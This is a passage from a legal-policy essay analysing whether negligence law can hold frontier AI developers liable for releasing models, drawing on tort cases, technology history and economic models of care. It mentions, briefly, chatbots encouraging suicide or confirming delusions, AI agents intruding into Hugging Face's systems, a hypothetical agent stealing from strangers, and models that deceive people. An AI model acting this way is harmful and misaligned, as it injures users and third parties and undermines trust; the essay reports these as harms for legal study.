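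But the club won, because balls had reached the road only about six times in roughly thirty years and the judges thought a reasonable club could ignore a risk that small. Lord Reid's remark therefore did not decide the case, and an American court would not have to follow an English decision anyway.

*Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) is better authority. A woman died after taking the diet drug Redux, and her mother sued the manufacturer, Wyeth. Pennsylvania's highest court said a manufacturer's duty of care ranges from warning about dangers, through stronger warnings, to withdrawing a drug or never selling it. A company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone." The ruling allowed the mother's claim to proceed but did not find Wyeth negligent.

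*Lance* shows that negligence can cover the decision to sell a product, but the court's test is demanding and fits AI badly. Under that test, a drug is too harmful for anyone if no group of patients is better off taking it. A frontier model may help millions of people and still be dangerous to a few users or to people who never used it. A plaintiff would need a test that weighs those harms against other people's benefits.

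Ramakrishnan cites a comment to the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. A federal appeals court quoted the comment in 1983, in *Matthews v. Ashland Chemical*. Under the comment, a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the social utility of what the defendant did, or of the way the defendant did it. The first alternative covers the release of a model as well as the precautions that went with it.

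### When a judge can keep the question from the jury

A plaintiff with all this support could still lose before trial, because a judge can rule that the developer did not owe the duty she claims. The Institute's Third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan also quotes, discusses claims that merely manufacturing a product is negligent. It says a court considering a no-duty rule may properly take account of "the competing social concerns and affected groups."

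Similarly, the California Supreme Court held in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) that employers had no duty to prevent their workers from bringing COVID-19 home to their families. Although the harm was foreseeable, the court declined to impose a duty because of what that much liability would do to the community, so the families had no negligence claim.

Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms or the policies of other branches of government. He thinks AI is different from driving because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, including the scenic detour, but does not accept the release of a potentially dangerous AI system on the ground that its harms are hard to predict or prevent. He finds it hard to believe that many judges would take the case away from the jury if a model encouraged a child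 to kill himself or stole from a stranger. Jurors hearing such a case would receive broad instructions like California's, which do not mention activity levels.

This may predict verdicts well, but it is less convincing as a claim about norms. People are horrified by a chatbot that encourages suicide, but many of them use chatbots every day and do not seem to think companies were wrong to release them. A jury that finds a breach because the outcome was shocking shows hindsight or outcome bias, and may not have weighed the decision to release at all. As AI becomes as ordinary as driving, judges may also become more willing to treat its risks as an accepted part of life.

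Legislation could help plaintiffs or developers. Ramakrishnan notes that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A large developer would struggle to argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable when a statute describes it. But California required safety protocols and did not forbid release. A judge inclined to defer to the legislature could infer that lawmakers had considered the danger and decided to allow these models.

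Ramakrishnan is also more cautious about imposing liability for misuse than for malfunctions. A model that is good at hacking might help criminals a little and defenders a lot, and he thinks releasing such a model openly may often be desirable. To avoid discouraging such releases, he suggests that judges should perhaps dismiss many negligence claims about misuse early, by finding no duty or no breach. His recommendation for these cases is close to Weil's prediction, although Weil regards the result as a defect in the law.

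### Behaviour that nobody could predict

Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that defended a release by saying it could not reduce the danger would risk punitive damages.

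This is weaker evidence than it seems. Weil predicts that developers will win by showing that they ran the usual tests, and OpenAI's answer in the Raine case, which calls some of its testing "state-of-the-art," fits that prediction. A company with a good record of testing has no reason to volunteer that its model is uncontrollable. Stronger evidence would come later, if a plaintiff conceded that the testing was good but argued that the release was careless anyway.

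A Georgia trial court faced a similar situation in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued for defamation and argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it made things up. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge answered that such a rule "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence." She reasoned that a developer could not operate a large language model at all without facing liability for every mistake, however careful it had been.

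OpenAI had also used a version of the defence that Ramakrishnan could not find. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) quotes its expert as saying that it is "nearly impossible to predict and prevent" every way in which a model might make this kind of error. The expert added that a developer could not feasibly check the accuracy of answers as the model produced them. OpenAI also described its efforts to reduce errors, which shows that a developer can make both arguments together. The case is not quite a counterexample, because of those efforts and because it concerned a false statement rather than dangerous misbehaviour.

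*Walters* is a poor test of Weil's account, even though the outcome appears to support it. Walters admitted that he suffered no actual damages. The judge also held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact. On negligence, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert. According to Goldman's blog, the case was so bad that it offers only limited lessons.

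Walters's argument, which the judge rejected, was also too broad. He claimed that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it could make mistakes. By that reasoning, selling any car would be negligent, because every carmaker knows that some of its cars will crash. To make the argument Ramakrishnan has in mind, Walters would have had to show that the risk of mistakes outweighed the benefits of release.

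Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes the judge's finding that OpenAI "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT," because it tried to reduce errors and repeatedly warned users. She therefore accepted that a company can release a model carelessly, as Ramakrishnan says, but she judged the release by the accompanying precautions, much as Weil would expect. The warnings would have mattered far less if the victim had been a stranger who never saw them, like the people whose identities Weil's hypothetical agent steals.

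Abungu (2026) is less confident than Ramakrishnan that existing law can deal with unpredictable behaviour. Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and AI agents may cause harm in ways that no human explicitly foresaw. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* proposes relaxing the foreseeability requirement when autonomous agents injure people, most urgently at the duty stage. Judges would decide duty using clear categories that favour plaintiffs instead of detailed inquiries into the facts, which juries would still examine when deciding breach. If foreseeability does stop many cases at the duty stage, a jury's lack of sympathy for the developer would not help those plaintiffs, because their cases would never reach it.

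Much depends on what "unpredictable" means. A developer may know from its tests that a model sometimes deceives people, without knowing when it will do so or how to stop it. Or it may have found nothing wrong, and know only that new models sometimes surprise the people who make them. The predictions differ as follows:

| The developer's position at release | Weil | Ramakrishnan |
| --- | --- | --- |
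| It left out an available safeguard that would have prevented the harm | Liable | Liable |
| It used every available safeguard but knew that a serious danger remained | Probably not liable | A jury could find the release careless |
| It used every available safeguard and found no specific danger | Not liable | A jury could still find the release careless, or infer fault from a serious malfunction |

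Ramakrishnan's argument is strong when the developer knew of a serious danger. *Lance* supports it, and few jurors would accept that a company may sell something it knows is very dangerous merely because the company cannot make it safer.

Weil's argument is strongest when the developer found no danger before release. To call that release careless, a jury would have to decide that general ignorance about these models made it unreasonable to release them, and by that standard nearly every frontier developer would be careless. A judge would probably regard that as a question for the legislature. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine doesn't fit well either. He justifies it by saying that a serious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either missed a precaution that would have detected the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway, but here the developer did neither.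 If the jury infers fault regardless, the developer pays for harm that it took reasonable care to avoid. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the doctrine would bring negligence "somewhat closer to strict liability in practice."

### What a jury would have to weigh

If courts do examine the decision to release a model, they can apply the Hand formula by treating "do not release" as a precaution. In the first invented case, a 1% chance of a $200 million harm remains after testing, and the release is worth $2.5 million. Holding the model back would give up $2.5 million to prevent $2 million of expected harm, so releasing it is reasonable.

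The answer changes if the court looks at the decision to start the project. The developer had not yet paid for the tests, so abandoning the project then would have cost only $1.5 million (the lost benefits minus the $1 million saved on testing) and prevented $2 million of expected harm. By the same formula, starting the project was a breach even though releasing the finished model was not. The two answers could differ much more often for real frontier models, because they are very expensive to train.

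Ramakrishnan's cases do not help much with the decision to build a model, because *Bolton* and *Lance* are about putting something dangerous into use. A model usually has to be in use before it can hurt anyone. The main exception is a model that does damage while the developer is still testing it, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Even if jurors judge only the release, their task is harder than judging a missing test, because they need to know all the remaining risk and all the good the model would do. If the release in the invented case were worth $10 million, neither starting the project nor releasing the model would be a breach. If the remaining chance of harm were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected harm would be only $200,000, and again there would be no breach. The broader inquiry that Ramakrishnan defends therefore makes negligence more complete but reasonable care harder to define.

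He answers the doubt about courts' competence by pointing out that they regularly consider whether a large residual risk makes a product unreasonably dangerous to sell. Courts do this for drugs, but clinical trials measure a drug's risks and benefits in a defined group of patients, and nothing comparable exists for a model that people use for thousands of purposes. But a developer releases only a few frontier models a year, usually after forecasting their revenue and writing down its reasons for releasing them. A court would therefore know much more about a release decision than about the truck driver's detour, though less than about a drug.

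The broader inquiry helps victims by making causation easier to prove. A victim who proves that the developer should not have released the model at all only has to show that the model injured her, not that a missing test would have prevented the injury. In a misuse case, however, the developer could argue that the criminal would have used a competitor's model instead.

### Cases that would settle the disagreement

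The best test would be a case like Weil's phishing example, in which the victim never used the model and sued only over its release, and the developer had used every recognized safeguard. The most useful ruling would be on the developer's request to end the case before trial. If the judge agreed on the ground that negligence law does not require developers to hold a model back, that would support Weil. If the judge sent the case to a jury and an appeals court upheld a verdict for the victim, Ramakrishnan would be right, at least in that state. A verdict alone would show less, because jurors do not normally explain their reasons and might have believed that some safeguard was missing.

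The developer's knowledge of the danger would also matter. If a victim won a case over a known danger, that would not show that negligence covers dangers nobody had detected. A ruling that the harm was unforeseeable would support Abungu's case for reform, but it would not show that courts refuse to examine decisions to release a model.

Plaintiffs have little reason to base a case only on the decision to build or release a model, because a missing safeguard is easier to explain to a jury. The pending chatbot suits mostly follow that pattern. In the suits that McGuireWoods (2025) describes, for example, plaintiffs claim that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse or end conversations about self-harm. *Winters v. OpenAI* may come closer to challenging the release itself. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the plaintiff alleges that before his injury, OpenAI acknowledged unresolved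 risks of "anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance" in its published report on the model. If OpenAI could show that nobody yet knew how to remove those risks, the court might have to decide whether it was careless to release the model anyway.

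## How courts have set standards of care for new technologies

Defenders of negligence often answer that judges and juries managed to decide what reasonable care required of the people who made and used steam engines, cars and aircraft when those technologies were new. The history mostly supports this, but courts took decades, and engineers, regulators and legislators usually wrote the detailed rules. All of them also had many accidents to learn from. Frontier AI may provide similar experience with common harms, but probably not with rare and very large ones.

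### Whether courts can judge a design at all

Courts seldom heard claims about product design early in the twentieth century and did not decide them regularly until recent decades, according to Owen's *Design defects* (2008). As these cases were becoming common, the law professor James Henderson argued that courts were the wrong bodies to decide them.

*Judicial Review of Manufacturers' Conscious Design Choices* (Henderson, 1973) examines trade-offs that manufacturers make deliberately, as opposed to mistakes. The parts of a design depend on one another. A stronger car roof protects people in a rollover, but it adds weight high up, which makes a rollover more likely, and it costs money that could have paid for better brakes. Henderson called such problems "polycentric," a term from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who compared them to a spider's web in which a pull on one strand changes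 the tension in all the others. Trials suit disputes that the parties can argue point by point, but Henderson thought they could not resolve polycentric problems. He thought courts should generally judge deliberate design choices only when a statute or an industry had already supplied a standard.

Twerski, Weinstein and colleagues (1976) were more optimistic. In their view, a court only has to decide whether the design on trial is acceptable, not design the product itself. If the design is unacceptable, the manufacturer can choose how to fix it.

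Courts kept hearing design cases, and Henderson and Aaron Twerski later worked on the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of products liability. The restatement generally requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. This makes the jury's task more manageable, because it compares two designs instead of searching for the best one. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that few courts have adopted this demanding requirement, but most now weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some form.

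Many features of AI models are polycentric. A developer could make an AI agent ask for permission before every risky step, but users who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Training a model to refuse more questions about pathogens also makes it less useful to vaccine researchers. A court could still compare the agent with a competitor's, or with the previous version, and decide whether the difference was reasonable. Abraham and Sharkey likewise think that courts can often avoid the problem of AI's opacity by applying objective standards to a company's conduct or its product's design, without reconstructing how the system reached its decision.

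Comparison helps much less when the plaintiff claims that the developer should not have released the model at all, because there is no alternative design. Henderson's objection is therefore strongest against the broad inquiry that Ramakrishnan wants courts to make into release decisions. But Henderson warned, in a later article that Ramakrishnan quotes, that if the boundaries of strict liability are indeterminate, disputes about them will also "defy rational, consistent resolution" in court.

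### Steam boilers and cars

Exploding boilers killed thousands of people on American steamboats in the nineteenth century. Congress first responded with an 1838 statute that made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the defendant could show that nobody had been careless. In 1852, Congress defined care in more detail by setting pressure limits and requiring regular inspections and licensed engineers.

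Courts still handled boilers on land. In 1864, a boiler at a paper mill in Schuylerville, New York, exploded and flew through several buildings owned by a neighbour named Losee. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), New York's highest court refused to hold the mill's operators liable without proof of negligence. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," wrote Judge Robert Earl, who thought everyone accepted some risk in return for the benefits. In a companion case, *Losee v. Clute*, the court held that the boiler's manufacturer owed no duty to a stranger like Losee, even if it had built the boiler carelessly.

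Neither decision specified how to build or run a boiler safely. Insurance companies worked on that by inspecting the boilers they covered. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote detailed boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a national code in 1914, fifty years after the paper mill explosion. From then on, a court could ask whether a boiler met the code.

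Courts took a similar course with cars. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed, and in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a carmaker owes a duty of care to people who did not buy the car from it. Sharkey treats the decision as a model of how tort law responds to a transformative technology. The court had little trouble with the standard of care, though, because Buick could have found the bad wheel by inspecting it. No court held a vehicle manufacturer liable for careless design without faulty construction until 1954.

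Sharkey's history also offers some support for strict liability. By the middle of the twentieth century, courts had concluded that people injured by mass-produced goods could not reasonably be expected to find out what had gone wrong in the factory. They made manufacturers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a hairline crack that causes a Coca-Cola bottle to explode, but moved back towards negligence when plaintiffs began to challenge designs. Courts therefore adapted the common law partly by no longer requiring proof of negligence where it was too hard to obtain.

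### Aircraft

For a time, American law treated flying much as Weil would like it to treat frontier AI. A model statute of 1922, which more than twenty states adopted, made the owner of an aircraft strictly liable for damage to people and property on the ground. In 1938, the American Law Institute classed aviation as ultrahazardous. Aircraft crashed often even with careful pilots, and people on the ground had no choice about the risk.

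The rule lost support as flying became safer and more common. The commission that drafted the model statute withdrew it in 1943, and many states later repealed their versions. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane ran out of usable fuel and came down on a garage in Seattle. The Washington Supreme Court required the garage's owner to prove negligence, and noted that only about six states still had strict liability for such accidents. By then, the federal government had been licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating crashes for about sixty years, so courts could compare a pilot's conduct with detailed rules.

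Strict liability for harm that early aircraft caused on the ground is the best precedent for using strict liability temporarily, until a technology matures and someone writes down how to use it safely. But it does not show that courts were unable to define careful flying in those years. Passengers generally had to prove negligence from the start, so courts were deciding what reasonable care required of pilots and airlines while also applying strict liability for harm to people on the ground. The special treatment of people on the ground makes more sense as a judgment about who should bear the risk that remains even when pilots and airlines take reasonable care.

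### Data security

Data security resembles AI safety more closely than boiler safety does, because the technology changes quickly and many of the incidents are deliberate attacks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began bringing cases over lax security in the early 2000s under a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and nearly all the companies settled. Wyndham, a hotel group whose systems hackers had broken into three times in 2008 and 2009, contested its case, arguing that nobody had told it what security the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court answered that the statute called for weighing costs and benefits, and that at least after the second intrusion, Wyndham should have realized that a court might find its security inadequate.

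A different appeals court was less comfortable with such an open standard. The FTC had ordered LabMD, a medical testing company, to set up a reasonable security programme after a file on some 9,300 patients became available on a file-sharing network. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the court threw out the order as unenforceable because it contained "precious little about how this is to be accomplished." A judge asked to punish LabMD for disobeying the order would have had to decide what reasonable security was without any guidance from it. The court was describing the same problem that critics of negligence see in AI cases, although this case concerned a regulator's order, and juries routinely apply equally vague standards in negligence cases.

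Victims' lawsuits have done little to make the standard more specific. State courts disagree about whether a duty of care exists at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2018 that an employer must take reasonable care of its employees' data, while Georgia's declined in 2019 to recognize a duty to protect personal data in a case against a state agency. Most suits end in dismissal or settlement. Equifax, which had failed to fix a flaw it had been warned about, agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million over a breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people. The case leaves little doubt that ignoring a known flaw is careless, but because it settled, no jury had to decide how much more a careful company would have done.

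Companies get most of their guidance on data security from FTC settlements, the payment card industry's rules and federal standards. Ohio went further in 2018 by giving businesses a defence to certain breach claims if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognized framework. After two decades, the law is fairly clear about the most basic precautions and much less clear about the rest. A frontier developer that left its model weights on an unsecured server would probably lose in court today, but the verdict would be much harder to predict if a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights in a sophisticated attack.

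### Driver assistance and *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

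The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the background. Autopilot only assisted the driver, who was supposed to watch the road at all times, and McGee admitted knowing this. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45-mile-per-hour limit on that road. However, according to the owner's manual, the steering feature was for highways and other limited-access roads, yet Tesla's software let drivers use it on two-lane country roads. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but had not sounded an alarm. In the three months that he owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly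 restrict his use of the system.

The plaintiffs sued for defective design under strict products liability, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but not for ordinary negligence. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims. She let the failure-to-warn claim go to trial partly because drivers might have had difficulty getting the information from a manual on the car's touchscreen. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that she thought a reasonable jury could find the design defective because Autopilot operated on roads it was not designed to handle.

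On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it.

Tesla appealed. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business groups describe three technologies that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

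- geofencing, to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

They argue that none of these was customary in 2019 and that the jury judged an old car with hindsight. They also point out that more sensitive braking can make a car stop for dangers that aren't there and get hit from behind.

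These groups have an interest in the outcome, and their point about custom is weaker than it looks. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a Cadillac with a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. Two of the three technologies were therefore feasible and already sold by a competitor, much as some tugs already carried radios before *The T.J. Hooper*. After an earlier fatal crash, federal investigators had also recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers more effectively. The groups' argument is stronger for the third technology, because the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that one of the plaintiffs' experts had never firmly concluded that the automatic brakes should have engaged.

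*Benavides* is good evidence that a jury can judge a complicated computer system. The parties disagreed about obscure technical details, such as which functions stayed active after McGee pressed the accelerator. But the jurors could understand that Tesla had told drivers not to use Autopilot on certain roads but let them do so anyway, and that it had a record of this driver ignoring its warnings. A comparable case against an AI developer might involve a company that prohibited some dangerous use of its model in its terms of use, and had logs of a customer doing it week after week.

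The case is a weaker example of setting a standard, because the jurors gave no reasons and a carmaker can't tell whether adding one of the missing technologies would have been enough. Other cases have also ended differently. A California jury cleared Tesla in 2023 in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to let the widow of another driver who died in 2019 seek punitive damages from the company.

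The standard is still not final, as the appeal appears to be undecided. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs defended the verdict in September 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate it in November, more than seven and a half years after the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

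### Social media and chatbots

Lawsuits over social media design are a closer analogy for frontier AI because the harm is psychological and depends on how each person uses the product. Sharkey calls them "trial runs" for AI litigation. Some courts have let claims go ahead on the theory that a platform should have included safety features or designed its recommendation algorithm differently, even though users contributed to the harm.

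In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for endangering children, but that verdict was under a consumer protection statute and did not depend on negligence.

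The Los Angeles verdict counts against the claim that juries need a settled standard before they can decide. The jury found the companies careless even though no technical standard limited scrolling or notifications and all the major platforms used similar features. The verdict did not specify which features would be acceptable, so it is much harder to say what a careful platform would have looked like. However, the trial was a test case for many similar suits, and if several juries hear much the same evidence, their verdicts will give both sides a reasonable idea of what the remaining claims are worth. Companies can respond to that even if no court ever states a precise rule.

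Chatbot cases have not got as far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the Character.AI app was a product, at least for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and several other families in January 2026. The court therefore ruled on whether such a suit could go ahead, but not on how careful a chatbot company has to be.

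*Raine v. OpenAI* would put that issue to a jury more directly. In its answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that its published safety scorecard shows the model passed. OpenAI also alleges that Adam Raine was already mentally ill, which bears on causation.

A jury would probably want to know who chose the tests and what they covered. A model can do well on single questions about self-harm and still behave badly after months of conversation with the same teenager. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If the company knew this before the release, a good score on short tests would be a weak defence. If it found out only afterwards, the jury would have to decide whether a careful developer would have tested long conversations in 2024.

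Several other suits against OpenAI also allege that it rushed the safety evaluation of GPT-4o. One also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board despite knowing that the testing had been cut short. If these cases reach verdicts, several juries may judge the same release decision. But *Raine* had produced no verdict when Ramakrishnan's article appeared in 2026. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February of that year, so any verdict will concern a model the company no longer offers there.

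### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan wants courts to make it easier for people like Garcia and the Raines to reach a jury. Under his malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff could get there by showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, without calling an expert on how the developer trained or tested it. The jury could then find a breach but would not have to. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find a breach unless the developer proved it had been careful.

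The idea comes from res ipsa loquitur, an old negligence rule whose Latin name means "the thing speaks for itself." If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window and hits someone, the victim doesn't have to show exactly what the workers did, because barrels seldom fall unless someone was careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. The 1838 steamboat statute worked like the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's proposal.

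Courts would need a definition of malfunction, and Ramakrishnan offers two, which courts could use separately or together. One covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a human had done it, such as theft. The other covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of the user or of other people. A chatbot would malfunction under either definition if it encouraged a user to kill himself, or confirmed a psychotic user's delusion that his family was plotting to murder him. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would most likely meet either definition too.

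He also has practical reasons for the proposal. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and plaintiffs may struggle to find an independent expert willing to testify against them. Many of the people who test frontier models for outside organizations used to work at the leading developers, and some probably still own shares in them. These organizations also depend on the developers for access to the models. Letting victims proceed without such an expert would make their claims cheaper to bring and worth more in a settlement.

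A possible drawback of strict liability is that plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate. In the car industry, injured people's lawyers have uncovered defects that led to recalls. Ramakrishnan takes this concern seriously but thinks it would be wrong to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He also expects plaintiffs to keep looking for evidence of specific failings because it can win them punitive damages. The early suits support this expectation, since the plaintiffs have made detailed allegations about OpenAI's decisions.

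A bigger difficulty is whether the inference is sound. A malfunction is good evidence of carelessness only if careful developers seldom have one. Suppose that 30% of frontier releases are careless, and that a careless release has a 1% chance of leading to a case in which the model steals from a stranger on its own initiative. What a theft reveals about the developer then depends on how often careful releases lead to the same thing:

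| Chance of a theft after a careful release | Probability that the developer was careless, given a theft |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 81% |
| 0.5% | 46% |
| 1% | 30% |

If careful developers can prevent nine-tenths of these thefts, a jury can reasonably conclude that the developer was probably careless. If they can prevent only half, carelessness is no longer the more likely explanation, and if care makes no difference, the theft is not evidence of carelessness. The doctrine therefore works best where safety techniques are effective and is least reliable for the unpredictable behaviour that leads people to propose strict liability.

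In the early years of aviation, many courts would not infer negligence from a plane crash alone, because too little was known about why planes crashed. They became more willing to do so as flying got safer and investigators gained experience. California's highest court approved the inference in a 1975 case about a small private plane. It may similarly be too soon to know which failures of AI models usually come from carelessness.

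Scale causes a further problem. Suppose people have a billion conversations with a chatbot every week, and it gives an outrageous answer in one of every hundred million. That is ten outrageous answers a week from what may be a very careful developer. Each of the ten victims could show a jury an egregious malfunction. The developer could respond with the overall failure rate, a kind of evidence courts already consider in car cases, but a jury reading the transcript of one terrible conversation may not give it much weight.

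Ramakrishnan would accept some of these mistakes because he thinks the victims should usually win anyway. But his doctrine only partly answers the argument for strict liability. It helps victims who can't prove what the developer did wrong, but developers still don't learn which precautions to take, because a jury can infer a breach from the malfunction without having to say what the developer should have done.

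### Rare and very large harms

Courts have dealt best with technologies that regularly caused similar accidents. Engineers could study the wrecks, and courts could compare each case with earlier ones. Suppose that one serious accident in twenty leads to a published ruling on what care required, which is probably generous given how many cases settle. Ten rulings would then require 200 accidents. Boilers and cars easily caused that many, and chatbots may too. But nobody expects 200 cyberattacks that each do $10 billion of damage, so courts would probably have too few cases to define reasonable care for preventing them in the same way.

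Sharkey suggests using products liability as an interim measure while governments work out how to regulate AI, because lawsuits bring out information that regulators need. She models this on drugs, which regulators approve after clinical trials. Some side effects appear only once a much larger and more varied group of patients takes the drug, and lawsuits help bring those to light. This approach could work well for chatbots that encourage suicide, but it offers much less for an AI system that might help start a pandemic, since there may be no injuries to sue over until the disaster happens.

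Courts are also slow compared with AI development. The crash in *Benavides* came about ten weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. The verdict came six days before OpenAI released GPT-5. By then, a ruling on which tests a careful developer would have run on GPT-2 would have been of little use. General principles last longer, such as the rule that a company has to respond to warnings about a known danger, but those parts of the standard were never in much doubt.

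Congress legislated for nuclear power, where the worst accident is both rare and enormous, before courts had worked out a standard of care. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a system of insurance and limited the industry's total liability, and a 1966 amendment allowed for what amounts to strict liability after an exceptionally serious release of radiation. Regulators decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was not serious enough to trigger that provision, so people who sued over it had to prove a breach of the standard of care. A federal appeals court defined that standard by the radiation limits that federal regulators had already set.

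No American regulator has set a comparable limit for frontier AI, so courts would have to rely more on what they learn from smaller cases. Rulings on incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion could establish how closely a developer has to watch its agents and how quickly it has to shut them down, and those precautions would also help contain a much more dangerous model. The chatbot suits could settle how seriously a company has to take objections from its own safety staff. But a developer could follow every lesson from these cases and still not know how much evidence it needs before releasing a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. A court would probably first rule on that question after an attack, too late to guide the developer in the case.

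## Precautions under an uncertain standard and under strict liability

A developer must choose its precautions before anyone is hurt, usually without knowing what a jury would later call reasonable. Economists who have modelled this problem since the 1980s have found that an uncertain standard can lead a firm to spend too little or too much on safety. In the simplest models, strict liability avoids both mistakes, but only if the firm can pay for the harm it does and collects most of the benefits of its product. Frontier developers may not meet either condition.

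### When courts know how much care is best

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared how well the two rules reduce losses from accidents. For simplicity, he ignored the cost of running the courts and assumed that people care only about average gains and losses. He sets out the same model in a later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005). In the model, a firm spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this total.

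Suppose that a developer can spend nothing, $10 million, $30 million or $35 million on safety before it releases a model that might do $2 billion of harm:

| Safety spending | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 5% | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 2% | $40 million | $50 million |
| $30 million | 0.8% | $16 million | $46 million |
| $35 million | 0.75% | $15 million | $50 million |

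Spending $30 million is best. Going from $10 million to $30 million prevents $24 million of expected harm, but the next $5 million prevents only $1 million.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for both safety and harm, so its expected cost is the total in the last column, and it spends $30 million to minimize that total. Now suppose the rule is negligence and the developer knows that courts require $30 million of safety spending. It can spend that sum and owe nothing, or spend $10 million and expect to owe another $40 million, so it again spends $30 million.

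Shavell points out that courts need to know much less under strict liability. Courts have to measure the harm under both rules, but under negligence they also have to find out how much care the firm took and how much would have been best. In the example, a court could identify $30 million as the best level of spending only if it knew the chance of harm at each level, and experts disagree about those chances for frontier models.

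A mistaken standard does limited damage if firms can predict it. The developer would comply if courts wrongly required $10 million or $35 million in precautions. If they required $60 million, it would spend $30 million and pay for any harm, as it would if hindsight bias were extreme. Being unable to predict the standard is a more serious problem for frontier developers.

### When the developer has to guess

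*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) added this uncertainty to the model. In this version, the firm knows only how likely a court is to hold it liable at each level of care. Taking more care then reduces the harm the firm may have to pay for and also makes a court less likely to find a breach.

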